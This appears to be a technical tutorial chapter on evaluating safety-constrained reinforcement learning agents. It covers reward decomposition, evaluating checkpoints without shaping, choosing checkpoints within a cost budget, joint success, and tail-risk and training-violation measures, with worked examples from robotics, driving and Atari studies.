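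A term's share of the return or of the variance doesn't measure how much the term influenced training. Once a robot has stopped falling over, a bonus for staying upright may supply 95% of the return and none of the variance, yet the bonus may be the reason the robot stopped falling. The shares are still useful for diagnosing a penalty that isn't working. If a collision penalty has almost no share of the variance, either collisions are rare or the penalty's weight is too small to matter, and an engineer can check which from the raw count in the next column.

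To explain a learning curve, an engineer can compare the mean of each term at two checkpoints. The changes in the terms add up exactly to the change in the total. Suppose the door robot's mean return rises from 5.2 to 8.7 while its success rate stays at 30%. Arrival contributes 1.2 points at both checkpoints. The mean distance gained rises from 6 to 8.5 metres, and collisions fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per episode, which adds 1 point. So 2.5 of the 3.5 extra points come from distance. Successful episodes cover all ten metres, so the average distance gained in failed episodes must have risen from about 4.3 metres to about 7.9. If most failed episodes ended at the time limit, the engineer should watch some of them to see what happens in the last two metres, rather than simply train for longer.

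### Subtracting an image model's bonus

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows how badly an undivided return can mislead. Tetteh and Fleming wanted to give a simulated car advance warning of collisions, because the safety cost in common driving benchmarks stays at zero until the car hits something. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to a Lagrangian learner. CLIP compares rendered frames with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A match with a desirable description adds a bonus to the reward, and a match with an undesirable one enters the multiplier update. The method leaves the environment's own cost unchanged.

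They examined the components on FormulaOne-L2, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car has 1,000 steps to follow a walled track past seven goals and 200 barriers. The reward grows with progress towards the next goal, and reaching a goal adds 10. Two of the methods they compared, CPO-Coupled and CPO-Decoupled, use the same learning algorithm but convert CLIP's similarities into a score differently. Averaged over three random seeds, CPO-Coupled ended training with a logged return of 21.6 and CPO-Decoupled with 63.9, at similar safety costs of 32.4 and 30.9. A statistical test on the logged returns gave p = 0.05, the lowest value possible with three runs per method.

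The bonus at each step is 0.1 times CLIP's score, so over an episode it amounts to 0.1 × the mean score × 1,000. Subtracting it leaves the return from the environment:

| | CPO-Coupled | CPO-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Logged return | 21.62 | 63.88 |
| CLIP bonus | 21.28 | 63.63 |
| Environment return | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The bonus made up 98% of one method's logged return and over 99% of the other's. Without it, their returns differ by less than 0.1 and the order is reversed. The original order is restored over the last five epochs of training, so there is no sign of a real difference. A constrained learner without CLIP had a logged return of only 0.74 and would rank last by that measure, but its environment return was the highest of the five methods whose returns Tetteh and Fleming broke down by term.

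The size of the bonus follows from its formula. CPO-Decoupled's score is $(u+1)/2$, where $u$ is the mean similarity between the image and the desirable descriptions, on a scale from −1 to 1. An image with zero similarity still scores 0.5, which adds 50 points over an episode. Most of the bonus is therefore a constant added at each step, regardless of what the car does. CPO-Coupled scores the desirable and undesirable descriptions jointly, which produces smaller scores.

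Tetteh and Fleming could do this subtraction after training because the weight was fixed, every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the logs included the mean score. Other versions of their method multiply the score at each step by a confidence value between 0 and 1. The mean of a product generally differs from the product of the means, so those versions would require logging the bonus itself.

When they ran the saved policies without the bonus, CPO-Coupled had a return of 0.09 and CPO-Decoupled 0.41. That gap is larger than in the training logs, but it comes from one policy for the first method and two for the second, because the interrupted runs left no trained policy to test. Either way, the gap is tiny compared with the 42 points in the logs or the 10 points for a single goal.

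### What the car's safety cost measured

No policy reached even the first goal in 1,000 test episodes, so a low safety cost doesn't show that a car can do the task safely. Across six methods, mean cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled and 0.99 with net progress, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely reflected less movement. But distance doesn't fully explain the costs. Cars trained with unconstrained PPO went about 2.5 times as far as those trained with the full CLIP method but had 22 times the cost. Among four methods whose cars covered similar distances, mean cost still ranged from 15.7 to 38.9.

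Whether CLIP appeared to help depended on the baseline. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds four times the budget. The full CLIP method had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 18.3% for one version of the constrained learner without CLIP and 2.5% for another. The 2.5% version used the same number of update passes and the same initial multiplier as the full CLIP method, while the other used a quarter of the passes and a different initial multiplier. The matched version is the fairer comparison, but it had only two runs of 20 episodes each, so its 2.5% is a single catastrophe. Tetteh and Fleming treat the comparison as uninformative about safety.

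Their logs were more conclusive about the multiplier. They recorded the cost and CLIP's score for every epoch of 189 training runs, so they could recompute each update without CLIP's contribution. This changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036 in any run. The contribution never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and budget had a median of 15.2. On this track, CLIP's scores were also lower on average before collisions than at other times.

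In another simulator, MetaDrive, the method did reduce the catastrophe rate in the hardest of three settings, from 31.6% to 19.4% over ten seeds. It raised the rate in the easiest setting from 14.0% to 32.7% over three seeds and made no detectable difference in the middle one. Some of the gain in the hardest setting may come from less active cars, because 28.6% of the method's episodes there had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% of the baseline's.

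Each row should also identify the checkpoint. In the same study, one training run had saved only its initial, untrained policy, which had a mean cost of 307.9. Including it would have raised its method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

### Predicted values for each term

A decomposition log records rewards that the agent has already received. A *decomposed value function* predicts how much of each term the agent will receive from now on. Russell and Zimdars described this kind of split in 2003. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, credit Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) with using it to explain how each reward term affects an agent's decisions. For a reward that is a weighted sum of terms, the expected return $Q$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ splits in the same way:

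$$Q(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,Q_k(s,a)$$

Here $Q_k$ is the expected discounted sum of the raw values of term $k$. Suppose the door robot is three metres from the door with a person in its path. For driving straight on, it might predict 3.8 for arrival, 2.9 for progress and −2.5 for collisions, for a total of 4.2. For going around the person, it might predict 3.6, 2.7 and −0.2, for a total of 6.1. The robot goes around, and the separate values show that it does so because of the expected collision.

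The formula holds only if the reward is linear. If the code sets negative totals to zero, as LeggedGym-Ex optionally does, the weighted predictions no longer add up to the value of the reward the learner receives.

Ruggeri and colleagues also split the prediction by time step, so a user can see when the agent expects each reward. They stop at a horizon of $H$ steps. With rewards between −1 and 1, the omitted part is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 36.6 for a horizon of 100 steps and 0.66 for 500, so a short horizon can leave out most of the value.

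Such predictions can explain a single decision, which an episode total can't. But they are estimates and may be wrong, particularly in states the agent has rarely visited, so they aren't evidence on their own of how often the robot hits people. An engineer can test them if the log also records each term at every step for some episodes. For each of many states from finished episodes, the engineer adds up the discounted rewards that followed for each term, then compares the averages with the predictions.

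If the reward code returns only a total, it has to be split into components before they can be logged. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model identifies the components in the existing code and rewrites the function to return each one separately, and a second model checks the result. The test case is a system of four connected water tanks, in which the reward components can compete with each other. The arithmetic check from the log would also be useful here, because running the old and new code on the same recorded steps shows whether the new components still add up to the old reward.

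### Language models that revise the reward

Designers who work by trial and error can use the log to decide what to change next. Eureka (Ma et al., 2024) automates this process. A language model writes several candidate reward functions as code, and the system trains a policy on each. The system then gives the language model a summary of how each reward term and a separate measure of task performance changed during training. The model uses this summary to write the next set of candidates.

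The separate terms give the model specific information to act on. If a term hardly changes during training, the learner may be unable to affect it, or it may already be at its best value. If one term is a hundred times larger than the others, the others may have little effect on training. The final task score alone would show that a candidate had failed, but not which line of code to change.

Term values can't be used to choose between candidate reward functions, because each candidate defines its own terms and weights. A model could double every term by doubling every weight. The task measure must therefore stay outside the code the model is allowed to rewrite. A search like Eureka's also makes the version column essential, since one project can produce dozens of reward functions with identically named terms.

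### Harms that no column measures

A complete log can still miss the most important thing an agent did. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a robot hand struck the table, but a log of success, joint speed and changes of action would have looked unremarkable. Checking that the logged parts add up to the total wouldn't reveal a harm that no term or cost measures, because it is missing from both the parts and the total.

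A column can also measure less than its name implies. CLIP's bonus came from descriptions such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and an engineer might well have labelled it "safe driving". Yet cars that exceeded their safety budget and never reached a goal received more than 63 points per episode from it. Before relying on a column, an engineer should compare it with a few dozen episode videos, including some with high values and some with low ones.

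## Running the evaluation without the shaping

A training log describes a policy that changes with every update and usually adds random exploration to its actions. To measure how one saved checkpoint behaves, an engineer has to stop the learning and run that checkpoint on separate episodes. Once the weights are fixed, removing the shaping changes the score but not the behaviour, unless the agent receives the previous reward as an input. The shaping is still worth removing because standard scripts report the mean return and use it to choose which checkpoint to save.

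### The run, step by step

```
env = environment with shaping and penalties off, costs on
env = episode recorder around env, before any other wrapper
env = normaliser around env, with this checkpoint's statistics
stop updating the statistics
switch reward normalisation off

for every scenario on the validation list:
    reset env to the scenario and its random seed
    run the policy to the end, without learning
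    write one row: success, costs, task reward, steps,
        step of first violation, reason for ending
```

Engineers often put the shaping in a *wrapper*, a layer of code around the environment that changes what passes through it. If the wrapper stays on during evaluation, the evaluation has the same faults as the training curve. This is easy to notice when the task reward is sparse. The door robot's task reward is 4 for arriving, so every evaluation episode must have a return of 4 or 0, and a return of 14 means the progress term is still active.

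Removing the wrapper can also remove code that the evaluation needs. If the code that subtracts the penalty also counts the collisions, the safety cost will be recorded as zero for every policy. A quick test is to evaluate a policy that acts at random, which should record some collisions. Wrappers can also supply observations. Quint and colleagues trained agents with an extra input for how close they were to a violation, and a policy trained with such an input still needs it during evaluation.

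The recorder goes on before any wrappers that change rewards or episode lengths. Otherwise, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper*, those wrappers also change the evaluation results. This order doesn't help if the shaping is part of the environment's own reward function. The engineer then needs a setting that turns the shaping off, or has to compute the task reward separately.

Many policies receive *normalised observations*, which the code computes by subtracting a running mean from each input and dividing by a running standard deviation. Suppose a distance sensor had a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 2 in training. A reading of 9 metres then enters the network as 2. If the statistics keep updating during an evaluation in a larger building and the mean moves to 8, the same reading enters as 0.5, which in training meant 6 metres. The same checkpoint then gives different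 results when the engineer repeats or reorders the episodes. If the engineer forgets to load the statistics and the normaliser starts from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the reading enters as 9, which in training meant 23 metres. A checkpoint that did well in training then fails from the first episode.

The code in Stable-Baselines3's *Examples* saves the normalisation statistics with the agent. For testing, it loads them, stops updating them and turns reward normalisation off. If reward normalisation stays on, the divisor differs between checkpoints, so their returns are on different scales, as they are in the training log.

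Each checkpoint should run on the same scenarios, or one may score higher only because its corridors were emptier. Using the same random seed may not guarantee this. If people's movements and the robot's sensor noise draw on the same random number generator, a change in the robot's route can also change where people walk. Storing the starting positions and the people's routes is safer.

An agent that can train on fixed evaluation scenarios may score well by memorizing actions. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested the Brute, an algorithm that searches for good action sequences and replays them. In the Atari game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural-network agent. Replaying worked because the game always started in the same state and responded identically to the same actions. When Machado and colleagues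 added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action, the Brute's average fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123. Evaluation should therefore use scenarios the agent hasn't trained on, and some randomness within episodes is useful.

Evaluation episodes must also stay out of the learner's memory, the observation statistics and any rule that adjusts the penalty weight during training. One sign of a leak is that training turns out differently when only the evaluation frequency changes. If the policy has trained on the validation scenarios, its success rate will drop on new ones.

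### Choices that change the result

Many policies assign a probability to each action. An evaluator can sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action, which makes the policy deterministic. Suppose the door robot goes around a person with probability 0.9 and drives straight on, hitting them, with probability 0.1. A deterministic evaluation records no collisions. If the robot samples its actions and meets five people per episode, it hits someone in 41% of episodes. A deterministic evaluation can also overstate collisions, because a robot that drives straight on with probability 0.55 when sampling will do so every time.

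Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* advises trying deterministic actions because they often perform better, and the library's evaluation function uses them by default. But Machado and colleagues report that in Atari games, policies that occasionally act at random tend to score higher than those that never do. The evaluator should use whichever version of the policy will be deployed. A constrained learner usually meets its cost budget with sampled actions, so an evaluator who switches to deterministic ones needs to measure the cost again.

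In simulation, it is usually better to let an episode continue after a violation. If the log includes the step of the first violation, the evaluator can later score the episode as if it had ended there, but can't recover what would have followed if the episode was stopped. Ending the episode makes sense when the real system would stop too, for instance because a collision triggers an emergency shutdown. A policy trained only on episodes that ended at the first collision may also behave erratically after one, and its later collisions are weak evidence about normal operation.

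Episodes that run out of time count as failures and stay in the denominator. If 60 of 100 episodes succeed, 10 end in a crash and 30 time out, the success rate is 60%, but leaving out the timeouts would raise it to 86%. The time limit is a choice, and every method in a comparison should use the same one. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for a limit of 30 minutes of play, partly to reward speed, and rejects proposals for no limit because an agent can circle forever in games such as Kangaroo.

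Separate evaluation runs take time, and they aren't always necessary for a rough picture of progress. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, found little difference between Atari scores in training and evaluation. Their agents took random actions only 1% of the time in training and 0.1% in evaluation. More exploration can widen the gap, and according to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, the training curve underestimates the agent's performance. The documentation recommends periodic tests of 5 to 20 episodes, which are enough to spot a collapse but too few to measure rare collisions.

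The evaluation interval needs checking when several copies of the environment run in parallel. Stable-Baselines3 measures it in calls to the whole group, so an interval of 500 with eight copies means one evaluation every 4,000 training steps. Two runs of the same total length but with different numbers of copies can therefore produce different numbers of checkpoints to choose from.

### Choosing a checkpoint

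Here are three invented checkpoints of the door robot, with a budget of 0.1 people hit per episode:

| Checkpoint | Mean metres gained | Success rate | People hit per episode | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9.6 | 40% | 0.02 | 11.1 |
| Middle | 8.5 | 70% | 0.08 | 10.9 |
| Late | 9.5 | 85% | 0.30 | 11.4 |

A script that keeps the checkpoint with the highest shaped return picks the late one, which is three times over budget. If the engineer first removes the over-budget checkpoints, the script picks the early one, because its extra distance and fewer collisions together outweigh its success rate being 30 points lower. Choosing by shaped return favours checkpoints that are good at collecting the shaping reward, even if training found better ones.

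Stable-Baselines3's examples include a script that saves the agent with the highest mean training reward over the last 100 episodes, but its documentation recommends using a tool that evaluates the agent separately. That tool also selects by mean reward, so it helps only if the evaluation environment has no shaping, and it doesn't account for safety cost.

A better rule, which the engineer writes down before training, is to keep the checkpoint with the highest success rate among those within budget:

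$$k^*=\arg\max_{k\,:\,\hat C_k\le d}\ \hat S_k$$

Here $\hat S_k$ and $\hat C_k$ are the success rate and mean cost of checkpoint $k$ on the validation scenarios, and $d$ is the cost budget. In the table, this rule selects the middle checkpoint. The rule should also break ties, for instance in favour of the lower cost. If no checkpoint meets the budget, training has failed to produce an acceptable policy, and the engineer shouldn't raise the budget to get one.

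The winner's validation score is too high on average because picking the highest score favors checkpoints that got lucky. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70% and the engineer tests each on 20 independent episodes, the best score will be about 88% on average. Luck also affects the measured safety cost. A checkpoint that violates the constraint in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of completing 20 episodes without a violation. Machado and colleagues point out the bias in the best score of a training run and call for a second, independent evaluation of the selected policy.

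The final test needs fresh scenarios, and its results should be published even if the safety cost exceeds the budget. Testing the runner-up on the same scenarios would bring back the selection bias. An engineer who expects the safety cost to be close to the budget can set a stricter budget for validation than for the final test.

Selecting a checkpoint also hides unstable training. In the game Centipede, Machado and colleagues found that an older method, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features, reached a high score early and then declined, while DQN had a lower peak but was more stable. For comparing algorithms, they recommend reporting the average score over the last episodes at several points in training. Someone who will deploy a single fixed policy can reasonably choose the best checkpoint, but should publish the whole training curve if the claim is about the algorithm.

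### Atari: training on clipped rewards, scoring the game

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained it on seven games. Because scores varied greatly between games, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that one learning rate could work for all seven. They evaluated the agents on the unmodified games. They warned that the change could hurt performance, since the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones.

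In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but clipping reduces that reward to 1, the same as for any other gain (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, which can lead to different behaviour from maximising the game score. If the evaluation had also used clipped rewards, an agent that ignored the ghosts would have scored almost as well as one that ate them.

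The raw score also shows when a distorted training reward helps. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents on 57 Atari games at once and measured their scores relative to human players. The baseline agent's median score was about 60% of human performance with reward clipping and close to 0% without it. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping helps because many Atari games happen to suit a strategy of collecting as many rewards as possible, regardless of their size. This explanation gives no reason to expect clipping to work for a robot whose penalties differ in severity.

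Later methods kept the original rewards and rescaled what the network learns to predict. PopArt, by van Hasselt and colleagues, normalises these targets, and the agent that used it on 57 games had a median of 101% without clipping. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compressing large targets then became the dominant approach. Reward scale can still determine whether learning works at all. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the A2C algorithm scored 0.993 on a simple game called Catch, but 0.002 when the training rewards were 1,000 times larger. With PopArt, it scored 0.996 at the larger scale. For another set of games, the paper reports the reward after removing the multiplier, because a factor of 1,000 could otherwise make a poor policy outscore a good one.

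Atari researchers also changed where training episodes end. A later version of DQN ended them whenever the player lost a life, to teach the agent to avoid dying, but still evaluated it on whole games. Machado and colleagues cite evidence that ending episodes this way can harm performance. They found both conventions in the literature and recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. Castro and colleagues then compared the two over five runs each and found a large difference in reported performance, though it was smaller for DQN. Results from a new agent trained on whole games are therefore hard to compare with published results from agents trained one life at a time.

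The same setting can distort an evaluation if the script treats each life as an episode. If a player scores 300, 200 and 100 points on three lives, the game score is 600, but the script would log three episodes with a mean of 200. Stable-Baselines3 ends Atari episodes at each lost life by default, which is another reason to put the recorder inside the other wrappers.

Even the raw score isn't a test of task success. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can raise its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the goal.

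### A reward that changes in two stages

With clipping, the training reward at least stays the same throughout a run. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, change it deliberately. They train simulated robots on the task first and add terms for how the robot should move, such as smoothness and low effort, once it has made progress. The reward at each step is

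$$r_w=(1-w)\,r_{\text{base}}+w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ contains the task reward and its shaping, $r_{\text{aux}}$ contains the terms for movement, and $w$ is the weight on movement. In the first stage $w$ is 0. When the base reward stops improving and is at least 1.5 times that of a random policy, the second stage begins and $w$ rises to its target, in the main experiments over 200,000 steps. The learner's memory stores both parts of the reward separately, so it can reuse old experience with the new weight.

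As with a changing penalty weight, the logged reward can fall even if the robot's behaviour stays the same. If the base reward is 0.8 per step and the auxiliary reward is −0.4, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the logged reward from 0.8 to 0.2. A script that saves the checkpoint with the highest logged reward would probably keep one from the first stage, before the robot had trained to move smoothly. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) adapts the auxiliary rewards as the robot progresses, so its checkpoints don't share a reward scale either. Comparing them requires a fixed measure, such as the success rate or a reward recomputed with the same weights for every checkpoint.

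Freitag and colleagues compare agents trained with different target weights by recomputing the average reward with $w=0.5$ for all of them. They also report success rates for four robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill3, a simulation benchmark, and for a mobile robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. With a target weight of 0.25, the curriculum raised average success on the arm tasks from 62.1% to 97.6%. For the mobile robot, average success across three target weights rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. At a target weight of 0.75, success on the arm tasks was close to zero with or without the curriculum.

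Ranking the methods by reward would sometimes have favoured the wrong one. On the mobile robot, the curriculum version of the TD3 algorithm had a slightly lower average reward than ordinary TD3 at every target weight, but equal or better success. Freitag and colleagues attribute the difference in reward largely to ordinary TD3 taking smaller actions and somewhat longer episodes, both of which earn more reward from the movement terms.

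These results average the last 50,000 steps of training over three random seeds, so they include exploration noise and don't come from fresh test scenarios. That matters little for a gain of 35 points, but more for the smaller differences. The safety of the mobile robot also remains unclear. Its episodes end when it reaches the goal, runs out of time or collides, and the reward has no collision penalty because Freitag and colleagues found that such a penalty mainly hindered exploration. They report the robot's success rate, but not how many of the 34% of episodes that failed ended in a collision. Logging why each episode ended would have shown this.

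## Reading success and cost together

A separate evaluation gives each checkpoint a success rate and a safety cost, but these averages can still be misleading because they don't show whether the successful episodes were also safe. A robot that never leaves its dock has a safety cost of zero. Another robot may reach its goal only in episodes where it breaks a rule.

*SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, warns that a policy can have a low violation rate because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the part of the task where it could do harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests similar robot policies, reports 3,324 episodes out of 18,000 in which the robot completed the task but violated a safety condition. A success rate alone counts all of these as good results.

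### Joint success and its bounds

Joint success combines the two tests episode by episode. Suppose two door robots each run 100 episodes:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived and hit nobody | 50 | 0 |
| Arrived and hit someone | 0 | 50 |
| Did not arrive and hit nobody | 0 | 50 |
| Did not arrive and hit someone | 50 | 0 |
| **Success rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **Episodes without a collision** | 50% | 50% |
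| **Joint success** | 50% | 0% |

Two robots can have the same success rate and the same violation rate but behave differently. For example, Robot A might work in empty corridors and fail in crowded ones, while Robot B reaches the door only by pushing people aside.

Let $S$ be the share of episodes that succeed, $K$ the share without a violation and $J$ the joint success. Every jointly successful episode counts towards both $S$ and $K$, so $J$ can't exceed the smaller of the two. For the lower bound, consider the episodes that go wrong. A share $1-S$ fails and a share $1-K$ has a violation, so at most $(1-S)+(1-K)$ of the episodes have either fault. The rest, at least $S+K-1$, are jointly successful. Therefore

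$$\max(0,\ S+K-1)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min(S,K)$$

If both shares are 0.9, joint success lies between 0.8 and 0.9. If both are 0.5, it can be anything from 0 to 0.5, as the two robots show. The gap between the bounds equals the smallest of $S$, $K$, $1-S$ and $1-K$. Separate averages therefore nearly determine joint success when either share is close to 0 or 1, and are least informative when both are near 0.5.

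Multiplying $S$ by $K$ gives the joint success only if violations are equally common in successful and failed episodes. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, 22% of successes and 58% of failures included a violation. Together with the count of unsafe successes, these figures imply a success rate $S$ of about 84%, a clean share $K$ of about 72% and a joint success of about 65%. The product of $S$ and $K$ is about 61%, which is too low. If violations were more common in successes than in failures, the product would be too high.

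An evaluator who has the episode log can count the episodes directly. Readers who have $S$, $K$ and $J$ can calculate the rest of the table. The fraction of episodes that succeeded unsafely is $S-J$, the fraction that failed safely is $K-J$, and the fraction that failed and were also unsafe is $1-S-K+J$.

The rule for calling an episode clean has to suit the cost being measured. A robot that brushes against furniture for five time steps in every episode meets a cost budget of 25, but its joint success is zero if any contact means an episode isn't clean. An evaluator who accepts such contact can instead call an episode clean when that episode's cost is at most 25.

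The names also vary between papers. *SafeStage* calls the joint measure the "safe success rate". *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) calls it "task success" and uses "goal completion" for reaching the goal with or without violations. In its comparison of methods that infer constraints from demonstrations, two rival methods often seemed to complete the goal when following a wall or wiping a surface, but most of those results were invalid because of violations. The paper's "task success" is therefore a different quantity from the success rate in another paper, and the two should not be compared directly.

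### Penalties and waiting in NormGym

The experiments in *NormGym* show how much task success and joint success can differ. The agent is a newcomer in a simulated public place, such as a café, and must reach two goals in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Five to nine other agents share the space, and a hidden norm applies to everyone. The benchmark has 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns or queuing in a zigzag. The newcomer can break the norm, but each violation brings a visible sanction.

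The researchers trained a separate DQN agent for each norm, for a million steps in the café. They did this with a plain feed-forward network (MLP) and again with a convolutional one (CNN). The reward at each step was

$$r_t = 10\,g_t - 0.1 - 5\,b_t - 20\,v_t$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the agent completes a goal, $b_t$ is 1 if it causes a collision and $v_t$ is 1 if it violates the norm. One variant removed both penalties. Another kept them and added a progress term, which paid 6 for each move towards the current goal and took back 6 for each move away. Each trained agent then played three new episodes in the café, for a total of 150 per condition. These are the results in per cent:

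| Training reward | MLP task success | MLP joint success | CNN task success | CNN joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 100.0 | 6.7 | 98.3 | 8.7 |
| With penalties | 10.7 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| With penalties and progress term | 39.0 | 8.7 | 54.7 | 7.3 |

Without penalties, the MLP agents completed both goals in every episode, so their joint success equals their clean share, 10 episodes out of 150. Adding the penalties cut task success by 89 percentage points and produced only two more jointly successful episodes.

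Task success gives half credit for one goal, so the MLP agents trained with penalties can have completed both goals in at most 10.7% of episodes. At least three quarters of those completed tasks were free of violations, up from one in fifteen without penalties. But the agents completed so few tasks that joint success barely changed.

The penalised MLP agents waited on an average of 55.4% of steps, and in 19.3% of episodes they did nothing else. The researchers suggest this may explain the low task success, and the reward formula supports that explanation. Waiting through a 200-step training episode reduces the reward by 20, the same as a single violation, while completing both goals adds 20. An agent that would commit two violations on the way therefore gets more reward by waiting. If the norm allows movement only on even turns, an agent that hasn't worked it out will commit two violations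 within a few steps. Indeed, the penalised MLP agents completed no goals under the 27 norms about procedures and queues. All 12 of their joint successes came from the 12 norms about where an agent may go.

The training curve would have looked encouraging because the MLP agents' return rose from large negative values to an average of −25.4. That average is close to the −20 an agent would get by doing nothing.

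With the progress term, the CNN agents' joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3% (19 episodes to 11). The researchers trained only one agent per norm in each condition, and the three test episodes for a norm share that agent, so the difference could come from as few as three training runs. On layouts the agents hadn't seen in training, joint success was between 1.3% and 4.0% in every condition. The results are weak evidence that the progress term made compliance worse.

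A planning program that knew the norm achieved 100% on both task success and joint success, so low joint success doesn't mean that the tasks are impossible. Without the norm, the same program still completed every task, but its joint success was zero because the shortest route in each test breaks the norm by design. Language models that tried to work out the norm also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher task success than GPT-5.6 Sol (90.3% against 86.3%) but much lower joint success (24.0% against 44.0%).

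Joint success covers only the rules in its definition. In *NormGym*, an episode must have no norm violations to count as a joint success, but it can include collisions. About 64% of the penalised agents' test episodes included at least one collision.

### Rare, severe episodes

Joint success also doesn't show how bad the bad episodes were. The mean cost includes severity, but it can't distinguish many small harms from a few large ones. Here are three invented policies, each with 100 episodes and a cost budget of 25:

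| Policy | Cost of its episodes | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Episodes over four times the budget | Mean of the worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 in all 100 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Uneven | 10 in 80, 60 in 20 | 20 | 20% | 0% | 60 |
| Rarely disastrous | 10 in 98, 510 in 2 | 20 | 2% | 2% | 110 |

All three policies meet the budget on average. The uneven policy looks worst by the share of episodes over budget, but the rarely disastrous policy has the most severe episodes, as the last two columns show.

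The last column is a tail average known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use it to find policies whose average cost is acceptable but whose worst episodes are not. With the costs of $N$ episodes sorted from highest to lowest, $C_{(1)}\ge C_{(2)}\ge\dots$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{1}{0.1N}\sum_{i=1}^{0.1N}C_{(i)}$$

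Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the safety budget. Of the three policies above, only the steady one passes.

A mean cost within budget only loosely limits the cost of the worst episodes. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average up to ten times the mean, which happens when all other episodes cost nothing. With a mean of 20, they can average 200. The mean would have to be 2.5 or less to guarantee that they average at most 25. Similarly, a policy whose mean cost equals its budget can reach four times the budget in a quarter of its episodes if the others cost nothing.

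Some papers report a percentile instead. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to reduce rare, high-cost episodes, and compares the 95th percentile of episode costs for a simulated four-legged robot. It uses the 80th percentile for a two-legged robot because the 95th stayed near 1. A percentile is easy to read but doesn't show how high the costs beyond it are. For example, the rarely disastrous policy has a 95th percentile of 10, half that of the steady policy. The choice of percentile, like the success test, needs to be fixed in advance.

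Tail averages need many episodes. With 20 test episodes, the worst tenth is two episodes, and a policy that has a disaster in 2% of episodes has a 67% chance of completing all 20 without one.

### Violations during training

When a real robot does the learning, violations during training matter too, and measures of the final policy can't show them. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, measure how far the cost exceeds the budget over the whole of training:

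$$\text{CumViol}(\pi)=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C^{\pi}(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat C^{\pi}(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ environment steps, $d$ is the budget, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The measure is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and an agent's episodes cost 75 during the first tenth of training and 15 afterwards. The overshoot is 50, or twice the budget, for a tenth of the time, so the measure is 0.2. The average cost over the whole run is 21, which is within budget, so Safety Gym's cost rate would suggest compliance. The *CRAX* measure still shows the early overshoot because it counts costs below the budget as zero overshoot.

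Tomilin and colleagues applied it to four constrained algorithms on the easiest version of eight tasks, with ten random seeds each. On a task in which a humanoid robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, all four met the budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, which a table of final results would not show. One of the three, P3O, had an average overshoot larger than the budget. P3O also learned fastest on average across the eight tasks.

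The fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, stayed within budget throughout but barely learned the task. Zero violations in training have the same weakness as zero violations in testing, so readers need to see them beside task performance. The budget can also be too loose to test anything. On two other tasks, no algorithm exceeded it, and even an agent trained without constraints ended within it.

The measure averages over time, so it doesn't give the total harm. If the agent in the example trained for twice as long, staying at its later cost of 15, its overshoot would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 although the early violations were the same. Anyone concerned about real collisions should also report their total number, as Mani and colleagues do for falls of simulated walking robots.

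Cost results also depend on which part of training they cover. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs with an average cost over the limit and the time an algorithm takes to get back under it. The share excludes the first 30% of training. That is reasonable for judging how stable an algorithm is once it has begun to learn, but it leaves out the stage when an untrained agent is likely to do the most damage.

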